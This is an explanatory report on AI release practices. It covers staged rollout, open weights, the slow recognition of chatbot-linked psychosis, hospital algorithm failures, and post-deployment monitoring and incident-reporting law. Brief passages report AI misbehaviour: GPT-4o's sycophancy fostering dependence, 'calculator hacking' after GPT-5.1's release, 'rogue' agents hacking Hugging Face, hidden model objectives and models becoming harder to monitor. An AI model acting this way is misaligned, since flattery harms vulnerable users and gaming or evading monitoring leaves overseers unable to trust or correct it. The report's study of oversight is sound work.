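OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced the suspension of Fable 5. TechSpot (2026), citing The Information, reports that customers needed the administration's approval case by case. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile groups had access.

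Breached.company (2026), a security news site, reports that roughly 20 organisations were approved, a figure OpenAI's announcement did not include. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July. Techopedia reports that OpenAI expected that rollout to take 24 hours, although free users got a less capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol. The release therefore went from a small group of organisations to a worldwide audience with no long stage in between.

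According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Trusted partners are well suited to finding interference, because they do real work and will complain when the model refuses a harmless request. But organisations vetted by the government have little reason to attack anyone, so seeing little misuse during the preview is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold against people who do. OpenAI relied on specialist testers to test the safeguards against misuse, and their work continued during the preview.

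The preview was also small. If each of 20 organisations had sent a hypothetical 10,000 requests a day, they would have made 2.6 million requests in 13 days. A service with a billion uses a day gets that many in under four minutes. Some outsiders had used the model for longer. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes the head of one AI company who had been testing it for months, but adds that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees and that independent review was limited.

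OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The objection is strongest for the defenders, because a delay harms them if attackers already have other capable models. But the preview lasted only 13 days, and the government wanted time to look for threats, which doesn't require a representative sample of users. The preview's value depends mostly on what the agencies did with the time, and neither they nor OpenAI have published enough to judge that.

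### Open weights and the missing rollback

A staged release works because the developer can stop the rollout and reverse it. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't recall the copies people have, change their system prompts, monitor their use, or keep people from sharing the files.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this adds to the harm. Suppose a developer discovers a serious flaw in a hosted model and replaces it three days later. Now suppose the same model has open weights, the developer publishes a corrected version at once, and owners replace half of the remaining faulty copies each year. If nobody makes new copies, total use of the faulty version after discovery equals

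1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 years

of use at the original level. That is about 175 times the exposure of the hosted model after discovery. Anyone who wants the flaw, perhaps because the old version is easier to misuse, will never replace it.

Any staged release of an open model therefore has to happen before its weights are published. A developer can run the model on its own servers first, offer it to a growing share of users, and publish the weights only after a waiting period. This helps the developer find faults that appear in normal use. It reveals much less about what people will do once they can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, since they can't do either while the developer controls it. Giving the weights to a few trusted organisations first would let them try such changes, but each recipient could leak the weights.

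Publishing a model's weights has some safety advantages. People who download the model decide when to change their copy, so a bad update like the one to GPT-4o can't reach every user overnight. Researchers can also keep studying a version after its developer has moved on. These advantages matter most for moderate faults that owners can notice and fix themselves, but they do little about a dangerous ability that one malicious owner could use against other people. A longer wait before publication makes more sense for such abilities, because a developer can still publish later but can't undo publication.

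### Learning from real use

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of versions to the public and using what is learned from each to improve the next. AI companies defend it by arguing that nobody can predict everything people will do with a new model. OpenAI argues that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests don't cover. For example, it says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A company that had not released its models would not have discovered that habit, and might first have encountered it with a much more powerful model.

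The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument. Within days of the release, users exposed a problem that OpenAI had discussed internally for months without creating a test for it, and OpenAI then changed its tests. But OpenAI could also have learned about the problem before release, because some testers had already sensed a problem, and deployment simulations like the ones it later ran can reveal some changes in behaviour. The argument is strongest for failures that depend on how people react over time, because no prepared test can reproduce those reactions well.

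The main objection is that these lessons come from failures that affect users who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, so people who asked for advice that weekend had no reason to trust the model less than they had the week before. CrowdStrike's customers could run an older version of its main program as a precaution, but before the crash they had no such choice for the detection files.

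Better notice and more choice would address some of the concerns about consent. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to offer an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, and CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where to install new detection files. But volunteers differ from other users, so testing on them gives weaker evidence than testing on a random sample, though a random sample involves weaker consent. A company could reasonably test on volunteers first, then on a random group that it has told about the change and that can easily switch back.

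Once a company decides to release an update, it can't avoid experimenting on users, because a full release is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. For ordinary faults, releasing to a small group first, with a quick rollback available, is easier to defend than a full release or a long delay. This argument is weaker when the harm can't be undone, and it fails if the developer learns of a problem and leaves it in place.

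Users also can't consent on behalf of people who never used the product. Many of the women in Grok's images had only posted an ordinary photograph, and Conger and colleagues quote one who wrote to the chatbot, "I didn't give you my permission". A release note or opt-in setting for Grok's users would not have protected her.

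## Harms recognised only after months or years

Some harms would go undetected in any staged release because they take months to build up or can be recognised only by comparing large groups of people. Chatbots' effects on mental health are the largest current case. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, doctors have described many patients whose psychosis worsened while they were using a chatbot, but nobody knows how often the chatbot was the cause.

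### What makes recognition slow

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots' safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions (fixed false beliefs) or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. OpenAI has also acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered across otherwise ordinary conversations.

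The harm also looks like an illness that existed long before the product. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A doctor whose patient believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission may reasonably assume that the patient would have had a similar delusion about a satellite twenty years earlier.

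Each family and each doctor usually sees one case, and often only part of it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents learned about her chatbot use only after they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, starting three months before the hospital visit. An adult's chatbot use is less likely to be discovered this way, because few adults have anyone who would take their phone away. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that some patients tell their doctor they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

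Even with a complete record of the conversations, researchers can't tell what caused an illness. One girl who became ill also had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but he had also taken drugs that can bring on such an episode on their own. To separate the causes, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot.

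### From the first warning to the lawsuits

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned about the risk nine months after ChatGPT's launch. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard based the warning on a "gut feeling" from trying the chatbots. Users and their relatives then began sending Østergaard their own accounts.

| Date | Event |
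|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | Østergaard publishes the warning in a psychiatric journal |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| Mid-2025 | The press reports severe delusions among heavy users, some with fatal consequences |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of crisis or dependence |
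| Late 2025 | An early clinical case report and the first results from Danish patient records appear |
| February 2026 | OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated several California cases |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue, and the first large American study of patient records appears |

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* accepted Østergaard's follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, in July 2025. The subtitle fairly summarises how far the evidence had come in two years, although most of the clinical reports had yet to appear (Østergaard, 2025).

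It is hard to say when OpenAI itself recognised the problem. Staff had discussed sycophancy before the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025. But the company did not announce until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model.

Lawsuits have since brought scattered cases together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its co-counsel filed four more private suits on the day the eight states sued, after a dozen earlier ones. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and using sycophancy to build dependence. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) counts 33 suits in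 the coordinated California proceeding. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules on defective products.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles a plaintiff whose 15-year-old son lived in Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal quotes the father as saying the family had felt their son was "totally safe". After the boy's death in April 2026, the family waited three months for information while the police examined his devices. They could not have complained to OpenAI during that time because they did not yet know there was anything to complain about.

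These are allegations, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. The proceedings may reveal internal documents and full conversations that researchers have never seen. But they can't show how common the harm is, because lawyers choose the strongest cases and conversations that helped people don't lead to lawsuits.

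### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The table gives these shares as numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports for that month. The last column assumes the shares have not changed since, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

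| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly, so if different people show the signs each week, many more people will show them over a year.

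OpenAI warns that its detection system makes mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when the signs are this rare. A system that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag about 400,000 of 800 million users, equal to most of the 560,000 in the first row. Missed cases would make the count too low. Expert judgment isn't a firm standard either, since clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies in such conversations were acceptable.

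The larger problem is that all these figures count people in distress, whatever the reason for it. By the World Health Organization's estimate, roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, over two million of them would have had it in October 2025 without any help from a chatbot. Let *N* be the number of users, *p*₁ the share who show signs of psychosis or mania, and *p*₀ the share of the same people who would have shown them if chatbots didn't exist. The number of extra cases is

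*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

OpenAI's estimate gives *p*₁, but nobody has measured *p*₀, and what OpenAI published is compatible with a *p*₀ equal to, below or above *p*₁. If *p*₀ is also 0.07%, chatbots cause no extra cases overall. If it is 0.06%, they account for 80,000 of the people in distress each week. If it is 0.08%, they prevent 80,000 cases, perhaps because some lonely or frightened people find the conversations calming.

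Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve this, because illness can also cause heavy use. Somebody in a manic episode may hardly sleep for a week and spend the nights sending a chatbot thousands of messages, even if the chatbot has no effect on the illness.

A good study therefore has to follow people from before they fall ill, and it has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

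*n* ≈ 7.8 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are now the yearly chances of a first psychotic episode without and with a chatbot. Suppose the first is 30 in 100,000. If chatbots doubled the risk, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for a year. If chatbots raised it by a fifth, they would need over 1.4 million in each. An increase of a fifth would still be a serious harm in a product with a billion users.

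OpenAI has enough users for either study, but it doesn't have their medical records, and hospitals don't have their chatbot conversations. People who avoid chatbots also differ from users in age, income and many other ways, and there are fewer of them every year.

### What patient records add

The best American evidence so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They identified patients whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes of those diagnosed with psychosis. In 28 cases, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse.

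That is 0.013% of the patients. Bergson and colleagues think this fits with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures measure very different things, so their closeness means little. OpenAI's figure counts possible signs among all users in one week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and counts only patients whose doctors asked or happened to hear about chatbots and wrote it down.

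Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose chatbot use was unrelated to their illness. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions during a first episode and so hear about chatbot use more often. All but three of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

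Staff recorded 24 of the cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. But that period covers more than half of the study's months, and ChatGPT's audience grew several times over during it. Most cases would probably have fallen after May 2024 even if GPT-4o had been no worse than its predecessor. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

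Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That rate, 0.07%, is about five times the Vanderbilt rate, partly because the Danish researchers also counted harms such as worsened eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Østergaard says these cases are only a small part of the total, which is plausible because doctors rarely ask patients about chatbots. The same records describe patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less alone.

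Research on the subject is still thin. Bergson and colleagues point out that most of the earlier evidence came from case reports, opinion articles and simulated experiments. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles. Those on AI psychosis propose several possible links, such as chatbots validating a user's delusions. The evidence makes it likely that chatbots worsen psychosis in some people who are already vulnerable, but it doesn't yet support any estimate of how many.

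OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. On the company's own set of difficult conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, the updated model met its standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The test is deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often either version meets the standards in ordinary use. It also measures only the chatbot's replies, and nobody has published evidence that fewer people became ill as a result of the update.

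### A health-risk score that measured cost

Two older algorithms used in American hospitals caused harm that was discovered through comparisons rather than ordinary use. Health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as additional help from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most common scores, which affected millions of patients. By industry estimates, similar tools covered about 200 million Americans a year.

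The researchers used the records of almost 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015 to compare Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses because Black patients had poorer access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

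Patients had almost no way to discover the bias themselves. A patient who wasn't offered extra help would not have known that a score existed, let alone that an equally sick White patient had a higher one. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs, the obvious accuracy check, would not have revealed the bias either, because the algorithm predicted costs well. Using it on ten times as many patients would have led to more biased decisions without prompting more complaints.

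Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the tool's manufacturer to test a version that predicted health as well as cost. This version reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. The test showed that the tool could be repaired, but not how many health systems received a repaired version.

### The sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of software for patient records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in June 2021.

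HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that researchers went back through 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with who had developed sepsis. At the usual alert setting, the model caught 33% of the cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, figures that *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also cites. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it therefore missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

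Epic disputed the result (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Nurses and doctors will have noticed the false alarms at once. The missed cases were much less obvious, because a doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert treats it and has no particular reason to report the missing alert. Someone had to collect all the sepsis cases to learn that the model had missed two-thirds of them. The study's results appeared about 20 months after its last patients left hospital.

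Epic released a second version in 2022, but the first large test of it across several health systems came only in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems, at settings that caught 60% of cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
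| Chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but the results vary a lot between hospitals. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all cases, so a setting that caught 60% of the rest caught about 42% of all cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* looked at individual alerts in another hospital population and found about 24 false alerts for each true one. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

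According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### What medicines can teach

Medicines are the obvious comparison, because drug regulators expect to find some harms late and organise the search for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants at least two good trials before it approves a drug, and it can then order the maker to run more studies, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. Of 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 were approved with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

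Serious problems still take years to emerge. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later withdrew the drug, added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or issued a safety alert. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

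Delays look shorter for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. It also counted routine additions to a drug's list of warnings, which are more common than the events Downing and colleagues counted, so the two medians are not directly comparable.

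If harms take years to establish even for products that are tested in trials, prescribed by doctors and monitored by a regulator, then a chatbot's first two or three years without proof of harm are weak evidence that it is safe.

The delay in recognising drug harms is a poor guide to how long the delay for chatbots will be. The recorded date of a drug's safety event is the date of the regulator's decision, which may come long after doctors first suspected a problem. Many drugs also have few patients at first, whereas a new chatbot model can gain hundreds of millions of users on its first day. A rare harm that appears soon after use should therefore be found much sooner in a chatbot than in a drug, if somebody reports it.

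Slow harms are harder to study with chatbots than with drugs. A pill has the same ingredients in its fifth year as in its first, and prescriptions record who took it and how much. OpenAI changes its models several times a year, and two people using the same version may have entirely different conversations. If a safety finding about GPT-4o had taken the median 4.2 years, it would have arrived in mid-2028 and described a model several generations old.

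### Does the Collingridge dilemma hold?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, people can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

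Østergaard sees this happening with chatbots. By Østergaard's account, social media had worldwide reach for 20 years before countries began to regulate its effects on young people's mental health. ChatGPT's history fits the first part of the dilemma only loosely, because Østergaard foresaw the danger in 2023, but there wasn't strong enough evidence to make a company or a government act on it.

It would be too generous to call the hospital algorithms' failures unforeseeable. Hospitals already had the records that revealed the bias in the risk score, and any of them could have checked the sepsis model's scores for a few months before letting it alert anyone. People learned of these failures late mostly because nobody had looked, or because those who could have looked had no duty to.

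The second part of the dilemma describes the sepsis model well. A better version existed, but each organisation had to decide to install it, and more than 100 had not. OpenAI can replace a ChatGPT model for everyone within a day, but users' dependence on a model can still make it hard to withdraw. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within about a week. Some of those who complained had become attached to GPT-4o in particular, which is one of the harms that OpenAI began measuring two months later.

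Because a chatbot is easy to change, OpenAI can respond to a suspected harm long before anyone has proved it, which is an advantage over a drug company or Epic. But each change also cuts short the time researchers have to study the old version, and if several things change at once, they may never learn which of them had been causing the harm.

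## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

A developer can change a chatbot as soon as it suspects a harm, but it first needs some sign of that harm. Complaints, lawsuits and hospital records arrive late, and many failures produce none of them. Developers therefore also use post-deployment monitoring, which means watching a system in real use to find failures and measure how often they occur.

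Monitoring a chatbot involves roughly six steps. The developer collects conversations, selects some of them, and runs software that flags suspicious ones. People review the flagged conversations, somebody decides whether they reveal a problem, and the developer acts. A failure can be missed or left unaddressed at any of these steps.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) catalogued the difficulties practitioners face. They did the work at the US standards agency NIST, mostly in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025 with specialists from government, companies and universities.

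### What each step loses

A developer can collect only the data that passes through its own systems, and often not all of that. The data behind OpenAI's deployment simulations, for example, left out business accounts and other companies' products. If a failure occurs mainly there, the developer could study its remaining traffic for years without seeing it. Many customers have no reason to watch for problems and report them, and one paper in the NIST review points out that developers don't otherwise know how those customers' products use their models.

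A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no traffic to collect. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Agents cause a related problem, because one task can pass through several companies' systems, each with its own log. Investigators then have to piece together a failure from partial records.

The developer then has to choose which conversations to study, since nobody can study them all closely. A random sample gives a fair picture of the whole but contains few examples from small groups. Choosing conversations that users rated badly finds more complaints but misses people who were happy with a harmful answer. Participants in the workshops also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. If the developer samples single replies, it will miss a user who drifts into delusion over several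 weeks.

Privacy limits both steps. Conversations can include medical problems, business secrets and details about people who never used the product. Removing names gives only partial protection, because the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio reports patterns across many conversations instead of showing individual ones. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended. Grouping conversations works well for detecting a habit shared by thousands of users, but a dangerous exchange that happens to ten people may go unnoticed within a larger group.

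The classifying software then needs criteria for recognising a failure. A monitor that checked only for known kinds of misbehaviour would have missed calculator hacking after GPT-5.1's release, as OpenAI's tests did before the release. Even when the kind of failure is known, a reviewer may not be able to label a case correctly. For example, judging whether a chatbot gave bad medical advice might require results from an examination the patient never had.

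Human reviewers can handle unusual cases better, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, as clinicians did when judging ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations.

Someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds, and one participant was unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. Without a threshold set in advance, a company under commercial pressure can keep asking for more data. OpenAI launched the April 2025 GPT-4o update even though its testers felt the model was slightly off.

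Finally, the person who recognises the problem may not be able to fix it. A shop can switch off a chatbot that gives customers false information, but only the model's developer can retrain the model.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and a service handles a billion conversations a day. Reviewers who read a random sample of 100,000 conversations should expect to find one case, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. At two minutes per conversation, the reading would take more than 400 people a full working day.

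Software can instead screen all one billion conversations. A good classifier might catch 90% of the true cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest.

| | Random sample | Screening everything |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| True cases among them | 1 on average | 10,000 |
| True cases flagged | – | 9,000 |
| False alarms | – | About 1 million |
| Conversations to read per true case | 100,000 | 112 |

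The screening flags 9,000 true cases along with about a million false alarms, so less than 1% of the flags are correct. Reading them all would take about 4,200 people every day. If the failure were ten times rarer, the screening would flag only 900 true cases and still raise about a million false alarms.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the flags. To discover that a failure exists, it can read a random 1,000 of them, which takes four people one day and should turn up about nine true cases. A random 1,000 conversations from the whole service would almost certainly contain none. But to help every affected person, such as everyone who tells the chatbot about a plan for suicide, the developer has to find all the true cases. That requires either thousands of reviewers or an automatic response that will also go to a million people who don't need it.

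A second, more accurate classifier can reduce the number of flags. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms, about 8,100 true cases and 10,000 false alarms remain, and nearly half of the flags are correct. This assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes, but if the first wrongly flags a crime novelist's request, the second may well do the same. If a fifth of the false alarms got through, only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

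The number of flags is also a poor measure of whether a failure is becoming more common. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.101%, perhaps because of a frightening news story, the software would raise 10,000 extra flags a day, which is more than the number of true cases it catches.

Together, these steps show how many failures monitoring can find beyond those users report. Suppose the developer can monitor 70% of conversations, so its logs contain 7,000 of the 10,000 daily failures. The software flags 6,300 of them. Reviewers read a random 1% of all flagged conversations, about 7,000, which include 63 real failures. If they recognise 80% of those, they find 50 a day.

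In the earlier model, user complaints took five days to produce the 50 reports staff needed. With about 30 reviewers, monitoring would find 50 cases in one day, but only if the software can already flag that type of failure.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's day-by-day account of the GPT-4o update is a rare public record of how quickly a developer noticed a failure and acted. OpenAI has also published its estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, and the results of its audit after GPT-5.4's release. These accounts show a large developer can find and act on some failures within days. But OpenAI chose which episodes to describe, so they are weak evidence of its typical speed.

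Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has cited a hack of the AI-sharing site Hugging Face by "rogue OpenAI agents" and expects such incidents to recur.

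In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own internal AI agents.

The NIST catalogue collects opinions and published remarks and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, so it can't show how large any of these problems is. Its workshops and literature search ended by June 2025, before most of the models and incidents of 2026. Workshop participants talked more about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the papers dealt with security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human interaction, which is where a chatbot's gradual effects on its users would appear.

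### How outsiders report flaws

Outsiders can find failures that a developer isn't looking for, but they need somewhere to report them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that people who found a flaw typically either emailed the developer and heard nothing more or complained on social media, and that neither route ensured a fix. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a better system for reporting flaws in AI models.

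The proposal starts with a standard report form, modelled on those for software vulnerabilities, that helps the developer reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce than those in most software because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. If a harmful reply appears once in 50 attempts, a developer who tries the prompt once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A useful report therefore includes the prompt, the model version and how often the failure appeared.

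Researchers also need legal protection. Many companies' terms restrict outside testing of their models, so someone who tests one in good faith may lose their account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and doing no harm. Without that promise, the most careful researchers may stop testing first, while attackers continue.

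The most ambitious part of the proposal is a shared disclosure centre, which would pass reports to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. Stanford HAI notes that flaws often carry over between models with similar designs or training data. Without such a centre, a jailbreak that one company blocks in a day might keep working on its competitors' models for months.

Sharing reports also has drawbacks. Every extra recipient could leak the details, as has happened with early copies of software patches, and some AI flaws have no complete fix, so publication can't be delayed until one is ready. An easier form would also attract more of the bad reports that PHP's security team already has to sort through, and an AI model can now write a convincing one in seconds. A disclosure centre would need staff to check reports before passing them on, or it would only move the backlog to the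 recipients.

Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to look for failures. Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew far more attempts than a small team could make by hand. But a bounty attracts effort only to the failures its sponsor pays for. It works well for jailbreaks, which a stranger can demonstrate in an afternoon, but not for a harm like worsening psychosis, which takes longer to demonstrate, however large the reward.

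Even skilled outsiders may lack the information they need. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of its training data, and the team without that access failed.

### Incident databases and their delays

Several public databases, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker, collect cases in which AI systems caused harm. Researchers can use them to compare cases that no single company or victim would connect. Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria and that the term "AI incident" has no settled definition, so the databases' totals are hard to compare.

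Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Cases reach databases late this way, because somebody first has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, and tell a journalist or a lawyer. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued OpenAI four months after his death, so a database that relied on reports about the lawsuit could not have recorded the case any sooner.

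Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were, just as undiscovered flaws make recent code look better than it is. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and each month the press reports a tenth of those still unreported. The database would contain 10 of a given month's incidents after one month and about 72 after a year. A plot of incidents by the date they occurred would therefore show a steep recent fall even though the rate had not changed. Plotting them by the date of the news report avoids that error but introduces another, because a famous lawsuit may lead journalists to look for older cases.

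Some harms don't fit a database of incidents. For example, no single patient's treatment revealed the bias in the hospitals' health-risk score. A database could include the study that exposed this bias, but it could not have helped anyone discover the bias. One paper in the NIST review raises the question of how an incident system can record a harm that thousands of people share and that may be invisible in each person's case.

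### Legal deadlines in December 2026

Newer laws require some developers to report incidents to the authorities instead of waiting for journalists. The table compares three of them.

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies, but with little practical effect yet |
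| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A determination that a critical safety incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

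Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the EU deadlines. A provider must also report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, even if the final deadline is still days away. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate and correct the problem, and inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, so up to 22 days may pass between a provider learning of an incident and the authorities acting.

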